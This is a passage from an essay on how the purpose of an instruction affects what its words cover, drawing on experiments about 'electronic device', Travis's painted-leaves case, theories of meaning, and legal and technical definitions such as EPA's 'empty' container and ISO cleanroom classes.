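If γ is 1, the purpose makes no difference. For rules without a stated purpose, the researchers divided the remaining weight, 1 − γ, among the three possible purposes according to how plausible people found them. This assumes that people guess at a rule's purpose when none is stated, which seems right.

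The best estimate of γ was 0.758, so about a quarter of the weight went to the purpose. The ratings in the next table are invented, but the scores use that estimate. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an object's score is the proportion of people expected to select it.

| Object | Category | Light | Noise | Score, purpose is to limit light | Score, purpose is to limit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
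| Flashlight | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Boombox | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tablet | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Candle | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

When the purpose is to limit light, the sum for the flashlight is 0.758 × 0.50 + 0.242 × 1.00 = 0.379 + 0.242, or about 0.62. Changing the purpose shifts the formula's results for the flashlight and the boombox in opposite directions and leaves the tablet's unchanged, which matches the participants' choices. But the formula predicts that more than a fifth of people would select the candle when the purpose was to limit light, and almost nobody did.

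Adding the two ratings is a problem because brightness can make up for not being electronic at all. In an earlier abstract about the same experiment, *Modeling the context dependence of artifact nouns*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues multiplied the ratings instead, so an object with a category rating of zero could not count however bright it was. The later paper discusses a compromise, in which a noun has some essential properties that multiply the whole sum and other properties whose weights depend on context. For "vehicle", an essential property might be that people can use it for transport.

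If every weight is free to change, an electric car might score too low to be a vehicle under a rule against air pollution, even though most people would say that a car is a vehicle whatever the rule is for. Essential properties would also help with this problem. Waldon and colleagues suggest that further constraints could guarantee that a car always counts as a vehicle, but they did not fit the revised formula to the data.

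### How much better the model fits

The model that takes account of purpose, with γ at 0.758, predicted selection rates slightly better than the model that ignores it, with γ fixed at 1. The correlations between predictions and results were 0.919 and 0.896 respectively. Squared, these show that the models account for about 84 and 80 per cent of the variation.

A gain of four percentage points is small, but most of the variation in the data is between objects such as tablets and candles, which any model that uses the category ratings can predict. A model that ignores purpose gives an object the same score in every condition, so it cannot predict any of the shifts between conditions. As the researchers narrowed the analysis to the objects that shifted most, this model's accuracy fell steadily, while the accuracy of the model that includes purpose held up. They ran this analysis after seeing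 the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it suggests that purpose matters a lot for a minority of objects and little for the rest.

### Looser use, or exceptions to the rule?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that purpose changes what "electronic device" covers. On one account, based on Lasersohn's idea of pragmatic halos, the noun always covers the same things, and the purpose only affects how loosely people apply it. The flashlight would not strictly be an electronic device, but it would be close enough when the managers are worried about light.

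Waldon and colleagues reply that a sceptic who holds this view has to say what makes a mobile phone strictly an electronic device and a flashlight not one. They also argue that loose use can extend a noun to things outside its strict meaning but can't exclude things within it. To explain why people selected the boombox less often, the sceptic would therefore have to say that it was never strictly an electronic device and that people had only been treating it as one. That is hard to believe, because the boombox's category rating was close to the maximum.

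Another rival account, which explains the boombox better, is that people often apply a general statement to fewer things than its words cover, as when a host says "everyone is here" and means the guests. Participants may have agreed that a boombox is an electronic device but thought the managers' rule was not meant to cover devices like that. Waldon and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens. Their example is a pacemaker, which many people would probably call an electronic device and still allow into the theatre.

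They doubt that it explains everything, because a manager can naturally add, "For our purposes, a flashlight counts as an electronic device." Someone planning a party who asks a friend to put all the bottles of Heineken in the fridge means the ones bought for the party, but would not say that the neighbours' bottles do not count as bottles of Heineken for present purposes. So people seem to treat the boundary of "electronic device" as negotiable, but not the boundary of "bottle of Heineken".

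This reply works well for the flashlight, which the remark brings into the category, but it is less convincing for the boombox. If the managers said that boomboxes were fine because nobody would see them in the dark, they would seem to be making an exception, which does not require denying that a boombox is an electronic device. A sceptic could therefore combine the two rival accounts, using looseness to explain the objects that came in and exceptions to explain those that went out. This combination is less simple than a single change of weights, but the experiment does not rule it out. Participants said which objects would violate or satisfy the rule, but never said, with the purpose in mind, which ones were electronic devices. Waldon and colleagues claim only that the results reflect a change in category boundaries "at least in part".

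An usher at the theatre door can act correctly without settling this, but the difference would matter if the managers used the noun again for another purpose. Suppose the next line of the notice says that the cloakroom will insure any electronic device left there. A visitor with a boombox would expect the insurance to cover it, even if the ushers would have let it through. Either the noun's boundary changed between the two lines, or it stayed the same and the ushers had been making an exception.

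### When text and purpose disagree

In legal scholarship, textualists give priority to a rule's wording and purposivists to its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested which group ordinary people resemble. One of their rules was "no shoes allowed in the house", which the owner had made to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the text of this rule without harming its purpose, while a guest with muddy bare feet follows the text but defeats the purpose.

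The researchers gave 200 volunteers, most of them Brazilian, cases of both kinds for this rule and three others. The estimated chance that someone would say the guest had broken the rule was 62 per cent for cases like the new shoes and 22 per cent for cases like the muddy feet. Text therefore affected the answers more than purpose did, but neither alone determined them. In an earlier study, 48 per cent said that a guide dog broke a rule against dogs in a restaurant.

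The preference for text depended partly on what else the researchers asked. In a later experiment with 364 people, some participants also said whether the guest deserved moral blame. These participants rated the new shoes as more of a violation than the muddy feet (4.58 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale). Participants who did not answer a question about blame rated the two about the same (3.46 and 3.54). Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their disapproval separately take the question about the rule to be about its wording.

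This design assumes that researchers can tell what the text covers before anyone considers the rule's purpose. Waldon and colleagues argue that this may not be possible for artifact nouns. If the purpose helps determine whether a flashlight is an electronic device, a judge cannot first establish what the text covers and then decide whether the purpose should override it. The argument works for flashlights but not for muddy feet, because a person who says that the barefoot guest broke the rule presumably still doesn't think that feet are shoes. Purpose can evidently change people's verdicts without moving the noun's boundary, which makes it more likely that some of the shift in verdicts in the theatre experiment happened this way too.

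How far people follow a rule's purpose also depends on whether they know it and how long they have to think. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, found that people were most likely to depart from a rule's literal meaning when they could infer its purpose from its text. When the person in the story knew the text but not the purpose, participants judged by the text. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, report human data on the effect of time. Among people who had to answer within four seconds, the share who said that someone had broken the rule rose by about 48 percentage points when the text was breached and by 39 when the purpose was breached. Among people who had to wait fifteen seconds, the figures were 66 and 24. If anything, people rely on purpose more when they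 are in a hurry, so they don't consider it only after working out the literal meaning.

When several people have to apply the same rule, they have a practical reason to stick to its wording. Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found a general preference for the letter of a rule over its spirit across fifteen countries, though its strength varied a good deal and was greater among legal experts. In one of the studies, pairs of players had an incentive to give the same verdict but could not communicate, which made them keep more closely to the rule's literal meaning. Ushers at separate doors of a theatre are in a similar position. If each decides by working out what the managers were worried about, one may refuse a flashlight that another would allow.

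## Does any word have the same extension on every occasion?

The philosopher Charles Travis has argued since the 1970s that practically no word outside mathematics has a fixed extension, even allowing for a few doubtful cases at its edge. The theatre experiment might suggest otherwise, since people agreed about tablets and candles whatever the rule was for. Hansen's *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?* outlines Travis's view that English words keep their meanings from one occasion to the next, but those meanings only constrain what people can use the words to talk about. On this view, what a word applies to on a given occasion depends on how a reasonable judge would understand it there.

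### The painted leaves

Travis's best-known example is about Pia, whose Japanese maple has russet leaves. Pia believes that leaves should be green, so she paints them and remarks that they are green now. A botanist friend then phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry, and Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green. Travis thinks that her first statement is true and her second is false. *On Travis cases* (Vicente, 2012) discusses a version in which a photographer who needs green leaves for a picture asks first.

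Suppose that the photographer and the botanist each tell an assistant, "Bring me some green leaves," and the assistant brings painted ones to both. The photographer has what she asked for and the botanist does not. A sceptic about fixed extensions can argue from this as follows:

1. "Green" has the same encoded meaning in both orders.
2. It applies to the painted leaves in the photographer's order, but not in the botanist's.
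3. The leaves are the same in both cases.
4. If an encoded meaning fixed an extension by itself, a word that kept its encoded meaning could not stop applying to a leaf that had not changed.
5. So the encoded meaning of "green" does not fix an extension by itself.

Vicente states the argument for whole utterances, which can have the same meaning but differ in what would make them true. The version for single words also assumes that the variation comes from "green" and not from "leaves", which Vicente denies. This version covers only one word, so the sceptic needs a similar pair of occasions for every other word to reach a conclusion about all words.

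The second premise rests on a judgment about an invented case, and Hansen gives reasons to be careful with such judgments. Travis tells readers the verdict along with the story. The philosopher J. L. Austin did the same with a story about a man who drives over a child's go-cart on his way to quell a riot. Austin says the man does so intentionally but not deliberately. When Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla reversed the verdict in the story, readers' answers reversed too, and readers given no verdict did not side with Austin. Travis's wording also has a flaw, since Pia says "now" in her first remark but not in her second.

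Hansen and Chemla therefore tested Travis's examples online with the verdicts removed, the stories in random order and the wording kept the same. Pia's friend wanted the leaves either for a stage set or for a study of leaf chemistry, and Pia answered either that they were green or that they were not. Participants' judgments matched Travis's in this case and in three others about colour. They also matched his about whether there is "milk in the refrigerator" when there is only a puddle at the bottom, which depended on whether someone wanted milk for coffee or had just been told to clean the fridge. The effect of context appeared even the first time participants saw an example of each kind, whereas with examples about the verb "know" it appeared only after they had seen several. This is good evidence that speakers share Travis's judgment about the leaves, though it does not show whether they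 were judging what "green" means or what Pia was trying to convey.

### "Cut", and a steak in concrete

Searle (1980), in *The Background of Meaning*, argues that a sentence's meaning generally applies to the world only against a background of assumptions and practices that are not part of that meaning. Someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to cut the cake who runs over it with a lawnmower. Yet "cut" does not seem ambiguous in the way that "bank" is. The background can also change. At a firm that sells strips of turf, an order to cut the grass is an order to slice it.

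One could reply that "cut" covers all these acts on every occasion. The stabbed grass has been cut a little, and the cake has certainly been cut. On this view, the speakers meant something narrower than the word's very broad extension. Neither the lawnmower example nor the turf example refutes this. Searle's remark about an order to "cut the sand" is harder to answer, because a hearer who knows the word still does not know what to do. If "cut" had a definite broad extension, the hearer should at least be able to say which acts would count. Pushing a spade through wet sand might count, but it is unclear whether drawing a finger through dry sand would.

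Searle's other famous order is for a steak with fried potatoes. The customer assumes that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete and that the waiter will not stuff it into the customer's pockets. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, agrees with Searle that such unstated assumptions help determine whether someone has met an order. The example shows less about single words. The meat inside the concrete is still a steak, and a waiter who wheels the block to the table has arguably brought it. The customer cannot eat it, but that problem is hard to explain by the extension of "steak" or "bring". The leaves are better evidence for the sceptic, because in that example one word seems to apply to an object on one occasion and not on the other.

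Searle's thesis was also more limited than the sceptic's. In a 1978 passage quoted in *A contextualist challenge*, he claims that literal meaning depends on background assumptions in "a large number of cases", not in all.

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what such examples show, mainly about how far the language determines a word's extension and how far the occasion does.

| View | What English supplies for "green" | What the occasion adds |
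|---|---|---|
| Fixed extension | One set of green things | Looser or narrower use |
| Rule with a gap | A rule that needs a value, such as which surface counts | The value |
| Thin meaning | Limits on what "green" can express | The concept itself |
| Rich meaning | A large body of information | A selection from it |
| Meaning eliminativism | Only past uses of the word | The respects in which a new case has to resemble them |
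| Recipe | An instruction to fetch one of a family of concepts | The choice of concept, if anyone makes one |

### A fixed extension and context-free meaning

If "green" has a fixed extension that includes the painted leaves, the botanist narrowed the word to leave out paint; if the extension excludes them, the photographer broadened it. Nothing seems to favour one description over the other. Most people would accept that an uncooked carrot is strictly raw, whatever a diner means by "raw", so the diner's use can be compared with that strict meaning. With "green", paint is enough for a chair, and nobody thinks that "Bring me the green chair" is loose talk, but it is much less clear whether paint is enough for a leaf.

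Minimalists, such as the philosopher Emma Borg, reply that people can know what would make a sentence true without knowing how to tell whether it is true. Every speaker of English knows that "the leaves are green" is true if and only if the leaves are green. On this view, Travis has confused truth with ways of checking it. Davies, in *Communicating by doing something else*, distinguishes two senses of "truth condition". One is how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts, and the other is what the world has to be like for it to be true. The minimalist's formula gives only the first, but the assistant with the painted leaves needs the second. Davies adds that formal semantics is mostly concerned with the first, so Travis's argument does not threaten it.

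The philosopher Jerrold Katz offered a more substantial defence. He defined the grammatical meaning of a sentence as the meaning it has in a "null context", with no information about the occasion. Speakers usually mean more than that, but Katz held that they could always have chosen another sentence whose grammatical meaning was exactly what they meant. Someone who says "Thank God, he's gone" could have said which man has left which room, and relies on context only to save words. Similarly, the owner of a lawn could have said "mow" instead of "cut", and the botanist could have asked for leaves with green pigment in them. If Katz is right, the variation in the second premise is in how people use "green", not in what the word means.

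Katz's defence works well against the inference from Searle's examples that "cut" has no constant meaning. One can study what an English speaker knows about a word without studying the purposes of everyone who uses it, and Katz's essay *Common Sense in Semantics* treats senses as an aspect of the grammar of expressions. But a sense of this kind does not obviously determine the set of objects a word applies to. "Mow the grass" doesn't specify how short, and a more explicit sentence would add words that raise their own questions. In *On Katz's Autonomous Semantics*, Jackendoff (1981) objects that a semantic theory that excludes speakers' beliefs and pragmatics would either omit many phenomena that people normally regard as semantic or miss important generalisations. The sceptic's conclusion can therefore be true even if Katz is right about the first premise.

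### Hidden values and ambiguous colours

Another reply is that "green" contains a gap that speakers do not pronounce, rather as "I" has to get its reference from the occasion. Vicente attributes versions of this idea to Zoltán Szabó and Jason Stanley, among others. A simple version is:

"Green" applies to *x* on occasion *c* if and only if *x* is green in respect *r*(*c*).

For the photographer, *r*(*c*) is the visible surface of the leaf, and for the botanist it is the leaf's natural colour. The rule is the same for both. Defenders of this reply can accept that the encoded meaning doesn't fix an extension by itself, but say that it does so together with the occasion. This would make the sceptical argument much less interesting, since nobody is troubled that "I" refers to different people when different speakers use it.

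Vicente objects that we would have to assume hidden gaps nearly everywhere. A new book can be a recent text or a fresh copy of an old one, so "new" would need a gap, and so would verbs such as "break". Hearers also don't have to fill such a gap in the way they have to work out who "I" refers to, because "Open the door" is a complete order even if the speaker has no view about whether to use a key or a shoulder.

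The values themselves need explaining too. Daniel Rothschild and Gabriel Segal let a predicate's content depend on unspecified contextual factors, and Vicente complains that this does not explain what makes a use correct. *Occasion-sensitive semantics* (2017) offers a simpler model, whose only contextual parameter is practical goals. It models understanding as dividing the ways the world could be, first by constant meaning and then by those goals. In the case of the leaves, the constant meaning might rule out a russet leaf with no paint on it, and the botanist's goal would then separate painted leaves from naturally green ones. However, one must already know how chemistry bears on paint to apply the model, so Wilson's complaint about standards of precision applies to it too.

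Kennedy and McNally have suggested that colour words are ambiguous. On one reading, "green" comes in degrees, so one leaf can be greener than another. On the other, it picks out a kind of thing associated with the colour, as "white" does with wine. The photographer would be using the first reading and the botanist the second. If so, the first premise is false, because "green" has a different sense in each order. This would account for the original orders, but the botanist might also ask for "the greenest leaves you have" and still not want painted ones. "Greenest" requires the first reading, so the ambiguity alone does not explain why painted leaves are excluded. An ambiguity in colour words also would not explain the case of "cut".

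### Rich nouns and thin words

Vicente thinks that "green" contributes the same thing in both orders and that the difference comes from "leaves". On this account, a noun's meaning is a large body of information. The meaning of "leaf" includes, directly or through the general concept of a physical object, the information that leaves have a surface people can alter. "Green" can therefore describe the surface a leaf has now or the one it had originally, depending on the occasion. Similarly, "Sign in blue ink" normally concerns the colour of the writing, but someone arranging bottles in a shop window may want ink that looks blue in the bottle, whatever colour it writes. Vicente can explain why these are the two natural readings, since the meaning of "ink" includes information about both how ink looks and what people do with it.

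An order without a noun of this kind may pose a difficulty. If the photographer and the botanist both say, "Bring me something green from the garden," the painted leaves still suit only one of them. Vicente can answer that "something" brings in the general concept of a physical object, which already separates apparent from original surfaces, and this answer seems adequate for paint.

Vicente holds that the occasion only selects among possibilities that the words' meanings already contain, which is less plausible for the turf. The meaning of "grass" would have to include both mowing and slicing, and the meaning of "sand" would have to include whatever a sculptor on a beach means by telling an assistant to cut it. People who have never heard of selling turf can understand the order once someone explains the business, so they must be able to add a possibility as well as select one. Vicente also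 acknowledges the obvious complaint that the account fails to distinguish what people know about the word "leaf" from what they know about leaves.

Travis and, in some of her work, Carston instead hold that encoded meanings are thinner than concepts. On this view, the meaning of "green" only limits which concepts speakers can use it to express. This fits the examples easily, perhaps too easily. Vicente objects that nobody has explained what such meanings are if they are not concepts, or how people get from them to what a speaker says.

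### Storing only past uses

A more radical view, which Recanati named meaning eliminativism, does away with encoded meaning. Thuns, in *Partial meaning eliminativism and literalness*, describes it as the view that people work out word meanings in context without relying on meanings that stay the same across contexts. If that is right, the sceptic's first premise is false because there is no encoded meaning to stay the same.

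Recanati sketches how a word could work on this basis. A learner called Tom hears people apply a word to a situation and remembers the pair. He applies the word to a new situation if it seems similar enough, and other speakers correct him when he relies on the wrong similarity. Tom ends up with a collection of situations in which people agree that the word applies, rather than a fixed list of conditions. The word fits a new case if the case resembles the stored ones closely enough in the respects that matter at the time.

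The respects in which things count as similar can depend on what else is being considered. Recanati cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's example of asking people whether Sweden or Hungary is more like Austria. When Poland is also in the set, people choose Sweden, since Poland and Hungary make an obvious pair. When Norway replaces Poland, they choose Hungary.

This accounts for the leaves rather well. Nearly every green leaf that Pia has met both looked green and had green pigment in it, so she never had to distinguish the two when using the word. Paint separates them, and each customer cares about a different one. The account also explains why nobody thinks to mention concrete when ordering a steak. Every steak the customer has ordered came without it, so its absence never distinguished one order from another. Recanati notes that a word can still apply to something that differs greatly from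 the stored cases, as "lemon" does to plastic lemons.

But Thuns points out that if speakers store only past uses, it is hard to say what counts as a literal use, and so what counts as narrowing or broadening. One could measure departures from a word's most common past uses, but then a vegetarian's use of "steak" for cauliflower may be a broadening in one household and ordinary in the next. Thuns thinks the unqualified view has little appeal and defends a partial version.

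### Recipes for concepts

Pietroski (2023) argues in *One Word, Many Concepts* that a word's meaning stays constant but does not determine its extension. On this account, the meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from a particular memory address, which may hold several related concepts. "Window" gives access to a concept of certain holes in walls and another of the framed panes that fill them. A speaker can use both in one sentence, by saying that the window the builders cut in the wall was nicer than the one they installed. A Negroni recipe similarly lists gin without specifying a brand, so a bartender who finds a bottle of another brand in the basement has more ways to follow the same recipe.

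Pietroski gives an example against the view that the meaning of "window" is a rule that assigns a concept to each occasion. Click and Clack cut a hole in a cottage wall and later fit a pane into it. One of them prefers the original hole and the other prefers the pane. A friend who trusts Click's taste, but does not know which he liked, says that the window Click preferred was nicer than the one Clack preferred. The friend has made a real claim without using "window" to mean either a hole or a pane, so there is no concept for the rule to assign.

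The friend might also tell an assistant, "Photograph the window that Click preferred." The assistant can ask Click and then take the photograph, so the order has clear compliance conditions even though the friend did not choose between holes and panes. An opponent will take this to show that "window" had a permissive sense that covered both. Pietroski replies that people do not count that way. If the pane is still lying on the floor beside the hole, it seems wrong to say there are two windows in the room. Similarly, someone carrying one volume containing two Jane Austen novels does not seem to be carrying three books.

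Pietroski concedes that these points about counting are not decisive and that a speaker might form a more permissive concept. The example therefore refutes a rule that chooses between holes and panes on each occasion, but perhaps not every rule. If it also refutes a rule with more options, Pietroski's conclusion is stronger than the sceptic's, because even the encoded meaning and the occasion together would sometimes not determine a word's extension.

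### Does communication need a stable rule?

If neither meanings nor rules fix what words cover, it may seem hard to explain how assistants ever bring the right leaves. The philosopher David Kaplan thought that a word must have a constant meaning that determines its content in each context, and asked, "Otherwise how could we learn and communicate with language?" Davies finds the same assumption in David Lewis, Michael Dummett and Jason Stanley. Stanley's version is the most relevant to instructions. He argues that if Travis were right, people could not coordinate their actions through speech as well as they evidently do.

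Davies answers that people can work out what a word covers from what the speaker is trying to achieve. To sail to the Isle of Wight, Sam has to hold the rudder in a way that suits the wind and the currents. An observer who knows the destination and the weather can tell how Sam ought to hold it, without consulting any convention about rudders. Speakers likewise use words to achieve their ends. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a student explaining a car engine says that a spark is produced inside the carburettor, and a classmate says, "He means the cylinder." The classmate knows about engines and the essay, and so knows what the student ought to be saying.

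To apply the method to the order about green leaves, the assistant identifies the botanist's aim, sees that paint would ruin a study of leaf chemistry, and concludes that "green" should not cover painted leaves. If the botanist means by "green" what she ought to mean given her aim, the assistant has understood her. The assistant does not need a rule for getting from contexts to extensions, so Kaplan's argument fails. Davies does not deny that "green" has a constant meaning, and an assistant who had never learned the word could not use the method.

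The method has two limits that matter for orders. It works only when the circumstances leave one sensible reading, and many written instructions reach people who know hardly anything about the writer's aims, such as a welder who reads "empty" on a petrol drum. It also assumes that speakers mean what would serve their ends. An owner who wrongly believes that mustard goes off in a week may intend "Empty the fridge" to include the mustard, although leaving it there would serve the owner's purpose. An assistant who reasons only from the purpose will misunderstand the order, even if the owner ends up happier. A shared rule would be useful in both situations, which may be why people write rules down, but that does not show that every word has one.

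### The best candidates

*Numerals.* Szabó, whom Hansen quotes with approval, points out that no scenario will make "The number is even" false of the number four. Searle, however, included "4 + 5 = 9" among the sentences that depend on a background. Four litres of water mixed with five of alcohol make less than nine litres, but that is a fact about the liquids, not the numbers. Likewise, an assistant told to bring four books may be unsure how to count a double volume of Jane Austen, but the unclear word is "books". Numerals can still be understood differently in ordinary instructions. Waiting nine and a half minutes will usually satisfy "Wait ten minutes", and a head waiter who says "Take four the bill" means the people at a table. An instruction to enter a four-digit code, however, requires exactly four digits.

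In geometry, a "triangle" has three straight sides with no thickness. Pietroski observes that "line" can apply either to such things or to visible marks, which have width, and the same is true of "triangle". In "Cut the sandwiches into triangles", the word applies to thick, crumbly objects, one edge of which may be a rounded crust. In a school music room, "Put away the triangles" refers to steel instruments with a gap at one corner. An ordinary instruction can therefore easily change what the word applies to, although a geometry teacher can rely on it staying the same for a whole lesson.

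The philosopher Hilary Putnam made "water" the standard example of a natural-kind word, and many philosophers take its extension to be samples of H₂O, allowing for some impurities. Pietroski accepts that the word has this use but doubts that it is the only one. Tea and Diet Coke contain a higher percentage of H₂O than some of what comes out of taps and wells, yet people call only the latter water. Instructions can narrow or broaden the word's extension. Someone told to "add water" to a car battery should use distilled water, not tap water. Someone told to keep water away from a laptop has not understood if they put a full cup of tea beside it.

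*Proper names.* A name can stand for different things on different occasions, although it seems to have the simplest possible extension, the one thing that bears it. Pietroski points out that "France" can stand for a roughly hexagonal piece of land or for a nation that is a republic. Someone told to colour France blue on a map of Europe has to decide whether to include Corsica, while an employee told to "ring France" should call the company's Paris office. Personal names vary too. In "Put Darwin on the top shelf", "Darwin" means a book or a bust. An identifier such as a machine's serial number is more stable, because people assign it to distinguish that machine from others. Even so, an order to delete a particular virtual machine may leave it unclear whether to delete its stored disk too.

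Logical words such as "and" do not apply to objects, so the nearest thing they have to an extension is a pattern of truth and falsity. "*A* and *B*" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. The instruction "Turn off the power and remove the cover" must also be followed in order, because an electrician who removes the cover first may be killed. Grice would have kept the pattern fixed and treated the order as an implicature, while Recanati would include it in what the speaker said. On either account, carrying out the instruction requires doing both things. But "Touch that wire and you'll get a shock" does not tell anyone to touch the wire. It is a warning, so even "and" does not contribute the same pattern every time.

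*Technical terms.* A zero-byte file is one that contains no bytes. The term has no obvious borderline cases. A file that contains a single space is one byte long, so it doesn't qualify, although many people would call it empty. Suppose a programmer says, "Delete the zero-byte files that the failed download left behind," and the folder also holds an empty file that tells the programming language Python to treat the folder as a package. The programmer would be angry to lose that file, but would say "I didn't mean that file", not "That isn't a zero-byte file". As with the boombox in the theatre, this looks like a limit on which files the order concerned. The term's extension could still shift, because some systems report both a file's length and the space it takes up on a disk, and the second figure can be zero for a short file. Someone clearing disk space could conceivably call such a file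 "zero-byte". In most instructions, though, "zero-byte file" is the best candidate on the list for a term whose extension stays the same.

Its stability probably comes from the computer as much as from the definition. Anyone can check a file's length and get the same number, and no one has much reason to argue with it. Legal terms also have official definitions, but more depends on them. Pietroski's example is "prorogue", the word for suspending a session of the British Parliament. In August 2019 the Queen ordered that Parliament be prorogued, newspapers reported that it was, and business stopped on 9 September. On 24 September the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament had not been prorogued, because the advice behind the order was unlawful. Afterwards, people could use the word for what had happened that month, or they could use it in the court's sense, in which Parliament had not been prorogued.

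### Clear cases without a fixed extension

The candidates suggest that hardly any word has exactly the same extension on every occasion. But the sceptical argument needs only one object that a word applies to on some occasions and not others, so it does not show how much extensions vary. If "chair" always applied to the same billion objects, and sometimes also to one footstool, its extension would not be fixed, but people could still ask for chairs without difficulty.

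A word has a fixed extension if it applies to exactly the same things on every occasion, whereas it has a stable core if there are at least some things it applies to on every occasion. An ordinary oak leaf in June is green for both the photographer and the botanist, so it belongs to the core of "green" across those two occasions, but the painted maple leaf does not. The clear cases in the theatre experiment show that a core can be large even when purposes differ.

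The size of a word's core, the set of things it applies to on every occasion, depends on which occasions one includes. At a stall that sells artificial fruit, "Put the lemons in the left-hand box" applies to plastic lemons and not to the real one in the stallholder's lunch. If every imaginable occasion counts, the core of "lemon" may therefore be empty. Across a year of cooking and shopping, however, it includes practically every lemon in the country. Travis's examples show that unusual occasions can't be ruled out, but people who give and follow instructions mostly deal with the usual ones.

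An assistant can use this when it doesn't know the purpose. If Pia's garden has an oak as well as the painted maple, the assistant can pick oak leaves and satisfy either customer. This approach can go wrong when the word describes a result, as with "empty" and the insulin in the fridge door.

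## Can a definition fix what a word covers?

Defining a word is the obvious way to make it cover the same things every time. Regulators, standards bodies and software teams define "empty", "clean" and "finished" because thousands of people who never meet have to apply the same word. Their definitions settle many cases that ordinary usage leaves open, but they also contain words such as "commonly" and "practicable", which readers can also interpret more or less strictly.

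### When a drum is legally empty

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has strict rules on storing and disposing of hazardous waste, but exempts the residue in an "empty" container. It has therefore needed a definition of "empty" since 1980. The current text, *Residues of hazardous waste in empty containers* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets two conditions for most kinds of waste:

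1. Someone has removed all the waste that they can remove by "the practices commonly employed" for that type of container, such as pouring, pumping or sucking it out.
2. The residue is no more than 2.5 centimetres (one inch) deep, or no more than 3 per cent of the container's capacity by weight. For containers over 119 gallons (450 litres), the limit by weight is 0.3 per cent.

In a standard 55-gallon drum, an inch and 3 per cent are nearly the same amount, about six litres of a liquid as dense as water. The rule is stricter for acutely hazardous waste, which EPA lists separately. A container that held such waste counts as empty only after three rinses with a suitable solvent, an equally effective cleaning, or the removal of a liner that kept the waste off the walls.

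*Managing Empty Containers*, a fact sheet from California's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC, 2009), explains the state's own definition of "empty". If the contents pour easily, the user has to remove them by "any practicable means" until no continuous stream runs from the opening, however the container is turned. If they do not pour, the user has to scrape or chip out as much as is feasible. The table applies both definitions to four drums.

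| Drum | What is left | Federal rule | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened resin | 2 cm, which pouring and pumping cannot shift | Empty | Not empty, if chipping it out is feasible |
| Thin solvent | 1 cm, which a pump would remove | Not empty | Not empty |
| Waste petrol | A tablespoon clinging to the walls after draining | Empty | Empty |
| Acutely toxic chemical | A film, with no rinsing | Not empty | Not empty |

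Under the federal rule, the drum with two centimetres of resin is empty and the drum with one centimetre of solvent is not. No threshold on a scale of fullness could give that result, so "empty" in the rule doesn't work the way Kennedy and McNally think the ordinary word does. Whether a drum is legally empty depends partly on what someone has already done to it and partly on what it held.

Some companies read the "and" between the two conditions as "or", which would have let them leave an inch of waste in a drum without pumping it out. EPA (1990) rejected this reading in a letter to the US Customs Service, explaining that the inch limit matters only when normal methods cannot remove everything. The regulation's layout adds to the confusion by listing the depth and weight limits as separate items, so the conditions run "(i) and (ii), or (iii)". A reader who groups the first two together could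 conclude that a drum under the weight limit is empty even if nobody has tried to pump it out.

"Commonly employed" is harder to define than "and". If every firm in a trade tips its drums for ten seconds, that may be the common practice, even if a longer wait would remove much more. California's "practicable" avoids this problem but leaves unclear how much effort a firm must make. The fact sheet includes a question about how an inspector could tell that a drum is "truly empty" when some liquid will always drip out. DTSC answers that drops are acceptable, but a continuous stream "could be considered a violation".

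The definition also applies only in waste law. Bierlein (2019), a lawyer writing in a trade journal, notes that companies must still ship an emptied industrial container as if it were full when it holds residue of a regulated hazardous material. The same drum can therefore count as empty under waste law but be treated as full under transport rules. The definition doesn't cover fixed tanks. According to NOAA's *Classification of Hazardous Waste*, an undated training page from the US ocean and weather agency, there is no similar guidance for tanks, and officials decide site by site.

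EPA wrote its 1990 letter because a customs official feared that inspectors might unknowingly expose themselves to hazardous waste in containers that were legally empty. The definition determined which paperwork companies could skip, but the inspectors needed to know whether a container was safe to open. Whorf's petrol drums posed the same danger, and a drained drum could meet the federal definition of empty.

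EPA's *Used Drum Management and Reconditioning Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2023) describes what happens to such drums afterwards. About 181 facilities in the United States clean some 40 million used containers a year, and 86 of them have had fires, explosions, spills or similar incidents. Many of the drums they receive do not meet the definition of empty, and even those that do can together hold a large quantity of waste. EPA considered lowering the inch limit, requiring rinsing and clarifying "commonly employed practices". It also considered requiring that drums going for scrap be "truly empty (not just 'RCRA empty')", RCRA being the law behind the rule. The agency still needed the ordinary meaning of "empty" four decades after the word was legally defined. The law firm Williams Mullen thinks it uncertain that any change will follow, and the inch limit was still in the regulation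 in July 2026.

### Clean air in a dirty room

The international standard for cleanrooms, ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015), replaces "clean" with nine classes of air. Each class limits how many particles of a given size or larger a cubic metre may contain. Apart from rounding, the limits follow a formula:

C = 10ᴺ × (0.1 / D)²·⁰⁸

Here N is the class, D is the particle size in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and C is the largest number allowed. For class 5 and particles of half a micrometre, the formula gives 100,000 × 0.2²·⁰⁸, or about 3,520, the figure in ISO's table. Class 9 allows 35.2 million particles of that size.

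Two technicians with the right equipment should nearly always agree on whether a room meets class 5. Two people judging whether a kitchen is clean can't agree that reliably. But the standard does not determine whether class 5 is clean enough for a given room. A chip factory might need class 5, while a packing room could use class 8, so somebody who knows what the room is for has to choose the class.

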